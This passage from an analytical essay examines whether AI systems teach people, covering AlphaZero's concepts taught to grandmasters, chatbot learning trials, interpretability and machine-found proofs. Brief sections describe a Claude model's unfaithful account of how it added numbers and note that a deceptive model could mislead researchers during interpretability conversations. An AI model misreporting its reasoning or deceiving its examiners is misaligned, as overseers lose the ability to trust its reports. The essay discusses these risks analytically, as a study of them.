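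Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in this space of numbers, given by a list of weights, one for each activation. A concept's strength in a position is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a layer had only three activations. A position on the line of play AlphaZero chooses might give (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and one on a poorer line (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 0.9 for the chosen line and 0.1 for the poorer one, so it could represent a goal of AlphaZero's play. The direction (0, 0, 1) couldn't represent such a goal because it scores the chosen line lower, at 0.5 against 0.6.

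The real search uses layers with up to 16,384 activations and makes this comparison at every step of the two lines. If v is the direction, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the preferred and the poorer line, the task is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v<sub>d</sub>|, provided that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

A list of zeros would satisfy this trivially, so something extra has to rule it out. Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero, so the direction uses only the activations required. To reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction, the researchers added other poorer lines that branch off one or more moves later. They also reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero tries to avoid.

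A direction found in this way may apply to only one position. The researchers therefore looked for other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a poorer one, and used these as teaching examples.

### Choosing what to teach

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers used several filters to remove them. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version probably learned late in training whatever led to its choice.

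The next filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained one copy on some of these positions and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested both on other examples of the concept. When the concept was good, the copy trained on it improved much faster. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

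The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions from each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many were used, and this removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

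The novelty filter compares games, though, not what players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent, and it would then look new. The test with people therefore also checked whether the concepts were unfamiliar.

### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first attempted about four puzzles for each concept, choosing a move and explaining their thinking. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

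| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16. That score matches the 44 per cent they had reported in an October 2023 preprint.

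All four players improved, and their low starting scores confirm that the puzzles were hard even for them. But a gain of eleven correct answers is weak evidence. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in eighteen. Schut and colleagues report a stronger result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of only 0.12. That error seems too small, because whole-puzzle changes with eight rises, three ties and two falls can't produce a standard error much below 0.3.

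Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed. They describe no control group, so the players may have learned only that the answer to these puzzles was usually a strange-looking move, and started looking for strange moves. They mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test could have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison for the programs they taught, so they have better evidence that a program can learn a specific concept than that a person can.

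The study still goes further than the earlier trials with novices, because if these grandmasters really learned the concepts, the machine added to what people collectively know about chess.

### A concept that nobody can state

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a white bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king's defences, though the detour seems only to have let Black move a pawn. In the main line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, by the usual count nine points of material for six, and stands better. White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

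Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near the white king to open up the position. Players usually avoid such sacrifices because they expose the king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance useful but "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by placing one's own pieces better. They admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the examples have in common. They also calculated how the new direction relates to those for known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These are useful hints, but a player couldn't work out the moves from them.

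AlphaZero doesn't state its concepts in explicit symbols, so it would not meet Michie's strong or ultra-strong criterion even if a large trial showed that grandmasters had learned every concept. This is the strongest case yet for giving a machine credit for teaching separately from credit for stating its concepts in symbols.

Without a statement of the concept, the grandmasters can't check whether they learned AlphaZero's concept or another one that happens to give the same answers in a few puzzles. They can pass on what they learned only by showing the puzzles to somebody else.

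Schut and colleagues have a good reason for avoiding words, however, because any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and a really new concept may need a new term. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) give this worry some support in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They examined a different neural network that plays at grandmaster level, and could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. The network may be using other concepts there, or it may be storing the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect. Either way, a program that had to explain its play in existing chess terms might leave out much of what makes it strong.

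Neither version of the AlphaZero study cites Michie, nor do Shin and colleagues. Schut and colleagues refer instead to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone. They seem to have arrived independently at the aim Michie set out in 1988, since they want people to demand that AI systems "teach us the fundamental principles behind their decisions".

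Examples may also help people state those principles. The researchers could ask a grandmaster who has learned a concept to name it and write down when it applies, then give the text to other strong players and test them on new puzzles. A control group would study the puzzles without the text. If the readers did better, people would have a new piece of chess theory that they could discuss and correct, although a person, not the machine, would have written it.

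## 2023 to 2026: whether help from AI assistants leaves knowledge behind

Unlike AlphaZero, which could not state its chess concepts, a language model can put almost anything into words. If someone asks a chatbot how to subtract 1/3 from 5/6, it writes out the steps, rewords them on request and supplies another practice problem. Such steps are explicit and symbolic, and most people can follow them, so a chatbot might seem to meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion by default.

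But Michie also required that people be able to use what the machine had stated. This requirement is easy to overlook with a chatbot, because the chatbot can do the task itself and improve its user's work whether or not the user learns anything. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired.

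Suppose a pupil solves 60 per cent of a set of problems alone, 90 per cent with a chatbot, and 65 per cent after losing access to it. The 90 per cent measures the pupil and the software together, so only the 65 per cent is evidence about what the pupil now knows. Even the five-point rise may come from practice rather than from the chatbot.

A comparison group only helps to show a chatbot's effect if the researchers decide who gets the chatbot. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, people could ask for AI help in the middle phase but not in the last, when those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute correctly and the others solved 3.86. This gap doesn't show that the help did harm, because weaker solvers may have asked for help more often.

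### Mathematics practice in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutoring version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing answers, and a third had no AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

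KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Those with the tutoring version solved 127 per cent more problems and scored about the same as pupils without AI. For example, if pupils without AI solved 20 practice problems and scored 60 marks on the test, those with the plain chatbot would have solved about 30 problems and scored about 50 marks, and those with the tutoring version would have solved about 45 and scored about 60.

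The plain chatbot was therefore harmful in the sense Muggleton's group uses, because its users ended up performing worse than people who had only practised. The tutoring version did no harm, but its users learned no more than that group, even though they scored much higher in practice.

### Fractions without a chatbot

A much shorter session can have a similar effect. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 people online and gave them 15 fraction problems, the hardest of which were like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a user could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent, while those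 who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

The 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a person who was bad at fractions could easily solve three with GPT-5. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weak members.

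They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank to six points, 71 per cent against 77 (p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. At the end they also asked people how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
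| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No access (comparison group) | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, although the groups had started with similar scores. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without access, so the hints seem to have done no harm but also taught them nothing. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have asked for answers and then put less effort into the last three problems, where correct answers didn't affect their pay.

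The assistant already had every solution, so a more capable model would not have prevented this loss. Its users did worse afterwards, it seems, largely because so many of them let it do the practice for them.

### Programmers learning a new tool

People in charge of a machine may also have to learn their job while using it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

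The programmers with AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz (p = 0.01). They were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code, and average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. People who handed the whole job to the assistant were the fastest, at about 19.5 minutes. These averages are rough because there were only 26 AI users across the six patterns.

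The quiz concentrated on the skills people need to supervise machine-written code. It left out writing code, because small syntax errors are easy to correct with AI or a web search. If AI use weakens supervisory skills, Michie's safety argument applies to programmers as it did to the operators at Hoogovens.

### Detecting polyps after using AI

A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

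The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648 (p = 0.009). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the software caused the drop, they lost some of a skill they already had.

The study was observational, however, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference strengthens the result. But the published account doesn't give the time doctors spent examining the bowel, or make clear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't change significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas was almost identical. Other researchers have since reported no sign of deskilling, so this study is a reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance but doesn't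 establish that AI makes them worse.

Zhou also cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with such software and 36.7 per cent without. A hospital that always uses the software might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill. That would clearly add to the stock of software while reducing the stock of knowledge, and the hospital would still need doctors who could notice when the software missed something.

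### Trials in which people learned more

In other trials, people who had help from AI later performed better without it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, November 2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository provided strong evidence of cause and effect. They concluded that students probably learn more if AI explains unfamiliar material to them than if it does their work, but that neither use consistently helps.

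In one of the more encouraging trials, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay on it. Those with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used AI for explanations than among those who used it for drafting, though the students chose how to use it.

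In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their scores were 0.258 standard deviations higher than with ordinary teaching, enough to put an average pupil ahead of about 60 per cent of the class. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the work, so the AI may account for only part of the gain.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 report on a British classroom trial, examines whether tutoring in one mathematics topic helped pupils with the next. Pupils helped by human tutors succeeded on the next topic about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, did better than the human tutors. Human tutors checked each of LearnLM's messages before a pupil saw it, so the trial is evidence about supervised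 AI tutoring.

Research summaries that report only positive findings deserve suspicion. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of papers that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 were favourable, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### What separates teaching from doing the work

It is unclear whether building chatbots that refuse to give answers would solve the problem. The tutoring version in the Turkish trial withheld answers and prevented the harm, but it also had guidance from teachers, so nobody can tell which feature was responsible. In a trial of 199 American students by Cao and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues include in their review, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation learned more than those who first received encouragement and hints.

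The two results may be compatible. Cao's students received answers as feedback on their work, whereas a pupil with a plain chatbot can get the answer before trying anything. An answer is more useful to someone who has just made a mistake and can see where. But making students try first does not guarantee that they learn more. In a trial with 97 graduate students, those who had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's did not score significantly better on the final test than those who could see the AI's hints immediately.

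The time students spend on a task matters too. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a presentation, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8 hours and did better on a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users may have learned just as much per hour, but they stopped sooner because the presentation was ready.

The same thing seems to have happened on a large scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 analysis of an online mathematics platform, compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which were harder to paste. After the release of ChatGPT, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the easily pasted problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting those problems right fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems, which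 would take a student from 80 per cent right to 75 per cent.

A tool can make students do some of the work by requiring them to succeed alone before they move on. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a similar rule with 6,997 American pupils. Adding an AI tutor to a mathematics platform did not improve learning overall. When pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before advancing, the tutor improved their results on one item they had practised, but not on the broader test.

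These trials suggest, though they don't prove, that people learn from a tool when they still do the thinking that the later test requires. An explanation can help by correcting a mistake or supplying a missing idea, but it is much less useful if the finished answer appears next to it and the user has no reason to read further.

### Explanations that are false or merely satisfying

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

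This explanation is an excellent lesson in arithmetic. A child who learns from it can add, and the stock of knowledge grows, even though the model used a different method. But it could mislead someone supervising the model about where the model is likely to make mistakes. An explanation has to be true of a subject to teach it, but people overseeing a model need an explanation of what the model actually does. Anyone can check whether a method of addition works, but if the model had discovered something new, an expert might be unable to tell a real explanation from a plausible invention.

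Even a true explanation can leave people thinking they understand more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how they worked. People who get an explanation from a chatbot don't have to try to explain it themselves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students in the Turkish trial who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned. In another trial from Walker and colleagues' review, Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 English pupils to study texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful. So asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing them.

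### A model that tries to teach

Chatbots mostly wait for questions, and a person who has misunderstood something may not know what to ask. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should take the initiative. Over a long conversation, the model would learn what the user knows and finds confusing, and choose its explanations accordingly. The user would also come to understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a network's internal parts.

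Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, and one of the paper's imagined examples continues it. A version of AlphaZero that could use language would introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37". It would find out which parts a player already understood, set puzzles just beyond the player's reach, and answer questions. This would overcome two weaknesses of the earlier work, in which the grandmasters had no statement of the concepts they studied and participants in the ILP trials could not ask about a puzzling explanation. An invented name would also avoid using an old word for a new idea, although somebody would still have to check whether the model and the player used it for the same concept.

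The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, since a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that researchers question a model while altering its internals and check its explanations against what they see. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking.

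They also worry that such conversations would be hard to evaluate, because every user and every conversation is different. This makes it hard to tell which remark helped, but researchers can more easily find out whether people learned. They can randomly assign people to have the conversation or study alone, then give everyone the same test without the model. The Turkish trial did this with hundreds of different conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, so that other people can check what a user has learned and have explicit statements to correct.

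*The Assistance Dilemma*, a 2026 paper, describes training an AI mathematics tutor by rewarding it for what its student can do alone afterwards. This is close to making Michie's ultra-strong criterion the goal of training, but the student was another language model, because training takes far more lessons than people could sit through.

A model may be a poor stand-in for a person. *Language and Experience*, a 2025 study of learning from advice in games, found that programs clearly learned better from advice written by a model than from advice written by people. For human players, the advantage of the model's advice was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26). In the circuit trial, language models also gave high ratings to explanations that did not measurably help people. *The Assistance Dilemma* acknowledges that its simulated student lacks a person's working memory. A tutor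 trained on such a student could learn to give explanations far outside the human window, and its training scores would not reveal the problem.

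## 2019 to 2026: discoveries by machine and their understanding by people

Many people could already do fractions and recognise adenomas before anyone tried using AI to teach fractions or detect adenomas. A pupil who learned nothing from a chatbot could still ask a teacher. When a machine discovers something new, there is no teacher to ask, and human knowledge grows only if somebody works out what the machine has found.

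### A test with a student and a referee

Mario Krenn and colleagues, in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), collected dozens of anecdotes from scientists who had gained a new idea with a computer's help. They distinguished three roles. The machine can be a "computational microscope" that lets people see what they couldn't otherwise observe, such as the movements of simulated molecules. It can be a source of inspiration, for instance when it produces a surprising result that people then explain. Or it can be an "agent of understanding" that arrives at the new idea itself, though they knew of no machine that had yet done this.

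To judge whether a machine understands, Krenn and colleagues adapted a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Roughly, scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can see the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. A machine would show understanding if it could do this with a theory and apply the theory in a new context. Krenn and colleagues also accept as evidence that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

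In the proposed test, a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the two separately. The teacher passes if the referee finds their explanations equally good in a range of contexts.

Krenn's test is close to the ultra-strong criterion, but it uses the student's learning as evidence about the machine, whereas Michie wanted people to learn for their own benefit. The two tests can give different results. In the invented chemistry trial, students who read the rules written by the program Metagol did much better than students who had only examples, but Metagol could not answer a single question from a referee. Krenn's test also lacks a comparison group. A bright student might work out the theory despite a poor teacher, and the referee would credit the teacher. Giving a second student only the data would reveal this.

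### Robot scientists

Ross King, who worked with Muggleton on the rules about mutation, has spent much of his career building machines that make discoveries. His August 2026 survey, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces two traditions back to his robots Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes. It expressed competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its conclusions were of the form "this gene codes for that enzyme", which a biologist can read in a few seconds and check by hand. Eve looked for drugs and concentrated on searching chemical compounds efficiently. King considers Eve the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, which can optimise a result without producing a hypothesis.

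A company's laboratory could find a better catalyst in the way Eve does without its chemists knowing why it is better. King wants more than this from an AI scientist, which by his definition must explain what it observes as well as predict it. He makes ultra-strong learning a central objective because he does not want people to have to take discoveries on authority. He also thinks human scientists are still better than machines at identifying questions that are important and not just tractable. This supports the same objective, because scientists could hardly stay good at this if they stopped understanding the answers.

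King grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 5, a system finds its own problems, invents its own concepts and produces knowledge with no human intervention in the discovery. The scale measures how little people have to do, so a system could reach level 5 while the people working with it understood less every year. Anyone who wants ultra-strong learning therefore has to make it a separate requirement.

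### Microscope AI

Chris Olah studies what goes on inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his own interpretation. One of the ideas is "microscope AI", a name coined by Nick Cammarata. Researchers train a network to predict something, examine it to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge themselves, never letting the network act. This is meant to be safer, because a system that controls nothing has far fewer chances to do harm.

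At the Hoogovens steel mill, engineers using microscope AI would train a network on the mill's records, learn from it how slabs behave between the rollers, and leave the operators in control. Michie would have kept the automatic controller running and made sure that the operators understood it. He wanted the mill to gain both a better program and better-informed people, whereas microscope AI uses the program only as a source of knowledge. Not using the program as a controller is a large loss if it works much better than people who have learned everything they can from it.

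Microscope AI also leaves people to explain what the network has learned. The network only has to contain the knowledge, whereas the ultra-strong criterion requires the machine to state it. Hubinger reports Olah's guess that networks become easier to interpret as their concepts approach human ones, and harder again as they develop concepts that people lack. If so, microscope AI would work worst on the networks from which people could learn the most. The AlphaZero study fits this guess, since researchers found directions in the network that grandmasters could partly learn but nobody could put into words.

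Researchers have had some success with biological models. In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou examined a network trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences. They used a second network to separate the first network's activations into thousands of features, and looked at which proteins activated each feature. One feature responded to a short pattern typical of one family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein that the reference database did not list as having the pattern, but another database confirmed that the pattern was there. Anyone can check this finding, but it is small, because biologists already knew the pattern and had only overlooked an instance of it.

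In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported a more ambitious case, a network that had learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. When the researchers inspected the network, they found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they described as a new class of marker for the disease. They could then build a simple model that used the lengths without the network. Other laboratories can and should test the claim on their own patients, because the way a clinic handles blood samples might also affect fragment length. Confirming the marker would still not explain why the disease changes the fragments.

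### Knowing, following and reusing a proof

Mathematics shows these differences more clearly than biology, because a computer can establish that a statement is true while nobody knows why. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about how much a quantum computer can save when it answers a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates the conjecture with a small polynomial:

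f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is a bit, 0 or 1, and f can stand for the quantum computer's chance of answering yes. The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, and the others have 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. f is between 0.1 and 0.4 when bit 4 is 0, and between 0.6 and 0.9 when it is 1. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate f to within 0.15 by reading only bit 4.

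With a longer string, the ordinary computer reads an influential bit, works out which of the remaining bits are influential, and continues until the rest hardly matter. This works if there is always a bit worth reading. Under the conjecture there is, because as long as f varies appreciably, some bit has an influence of at least one divided by a fixed power of the polynomial's degree, however long the string is. The conjecture therefore implies that on most inputs the quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks than the ordinary one.

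The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on this problem using an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote two days after the announcement that he did not yet understand the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it and understood it.

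Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan could follow the proof and had already written an exposition of it for other experts. They were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case themselves in August. The proof also drew on earlier human work, so many of its ingredients were familiar. They told PSI that everything came together "in a rather magical way".

A mathematician who can follow a proof may still be unable to use its ideas elsewhere. A student can check each line of McCarthy's argument about the dominoes and still not think of colouring the squares in the next puzzle. PSI's system went on to related problems and improved its own result twice. People would show that they can reuse a proof's ideas by proving new theorems with them, which may take months or years.

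Knowing that the theorem was true was nevertheless enough for its main application, because Aaronson and Ambainis had shown in 2009 what it would imply for quantum computers. That conclusion followed as soon as Lean accepted the proof. But people still had to understand what the theorem stated. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told his followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". As Aaronson pointed out, the theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method of factoring numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern.

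### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates this by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a weaker one, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

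There was no accompanying paper. Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. Reading that many pages at ten a day would take more than sixteen years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

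King recommends logic for machine science partly because people can understand it and see how a conclusion follows. People can follow each line of Alpöge's library in this way, but the whole is unreadable. Quinlan's 177-node chess tree had the same defect on a far smaller scale. Michie's strong criterion requires explicit symbols, which the proof clearly has, but in this form it doesn't help people do anything except check it.

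The proof's size may exaggerate its difficulty. Alpöge admitted that he had not tried to be brief and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. He could also outline the strategy, which descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument settling the corresponding question for polynomials in place of whole numbers. Mathematicians could therefore ask an author about the plan, which the chess masters at Toronto could not usefully do with Thompson. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, thought this would help. He ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were and put this one last, behind two about fluid flow that people could at least read.

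People began trying to understand the proof at once. By 22 November Rubinstein (2026) had posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates that he proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026) followed on 2 December with *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which gives a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.

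These guides resemble the two-layer software that Muggleton and Michie proposed in 1996, with a readable account on top and a machine-checked layer underneath. Michie accepted black boxes at the lowest levels of a theory, but the pieces missing from these guides are probably more than minor details, since Rubinstein could take much of the rest from existing literature. A reader can now see how the parts fit together, but has to rely on Lean for those that may be most original.

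Mathematicians have an advantage over people who ask a chatbot about its own reasoning. If an AI system offers a simpler version of a step, they can check it with Lean, which will reject an invalid step even if it looks plausible. Lean can't check whether the simpler version is more enlightening.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that in October experts were able to explain an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement about the same problem. So it's too early to conclude that the full proof has no explanation short enough for people to follow.

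### Whether a verified result is enough

Someone could reply that mathematicians don't need the explanation. They use theorems all the time without having read the proofs, and a certificate from Lean is more reliable than a tired referee. Many papers also begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalised hypothesis holds. For a number of 100 digits, about 106,000 trial values are enough. On 20 November the test became certain, and its users don't need to read a line of the proof. (A slower method had given certainty without the hypothesis since 2002.)

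A bare answer can also correct experts. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) described his shock when OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. By the school method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI proved that with the best possible methods the factor is about 4.8. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was four, and now nobody need waste years looking for a method that achieves that. Chess players learned in the same way, from a database, that two bishops beat a knight. Aaronson does not say that such answers make understanding unnecessary, and after the earlier proof he wondered when people would have time to digest it all.

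De Toffoli and Duede take nearly the opposite position in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight, so Alpöge's library does not qualify. This use of the word is awkward, because the theorem is established and Miller's test works. As with Popper's unread table of logarithms, much of the disagreement is about a word. Their complaint is stronger as a claim about what mathematics is for. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that a count of theorems is a poor measure of it. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt thinks that mathematicians given a library of every possible proof would be delighted and would get straight to work, because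 their job is already to try to understand things.

The case for verified results is good when people want to apply a theorem whose consequences they have already worked out, but weaker when they want the method. People put so much effort into the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to bring ideas that would solve other problems, and they can't learn those ideas from a certificate. An AI system might use the ideas itself, as PSI's did, and then the stock of verified theorems would grow quickly while people fell further behind in understanding them.

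Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, but one account in the Boston Review treats it as the abilities that let someone reason successfully. Researchers could test understanding of that kind in Michie's way. They could give one group of graduate students an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and another group only the theorem and the earlier papers. After equal study time, both groups would put their notes away and try new problems for which the proof's ideas are useful. If the first group did better, the exposition would have taught them something they could reuse.

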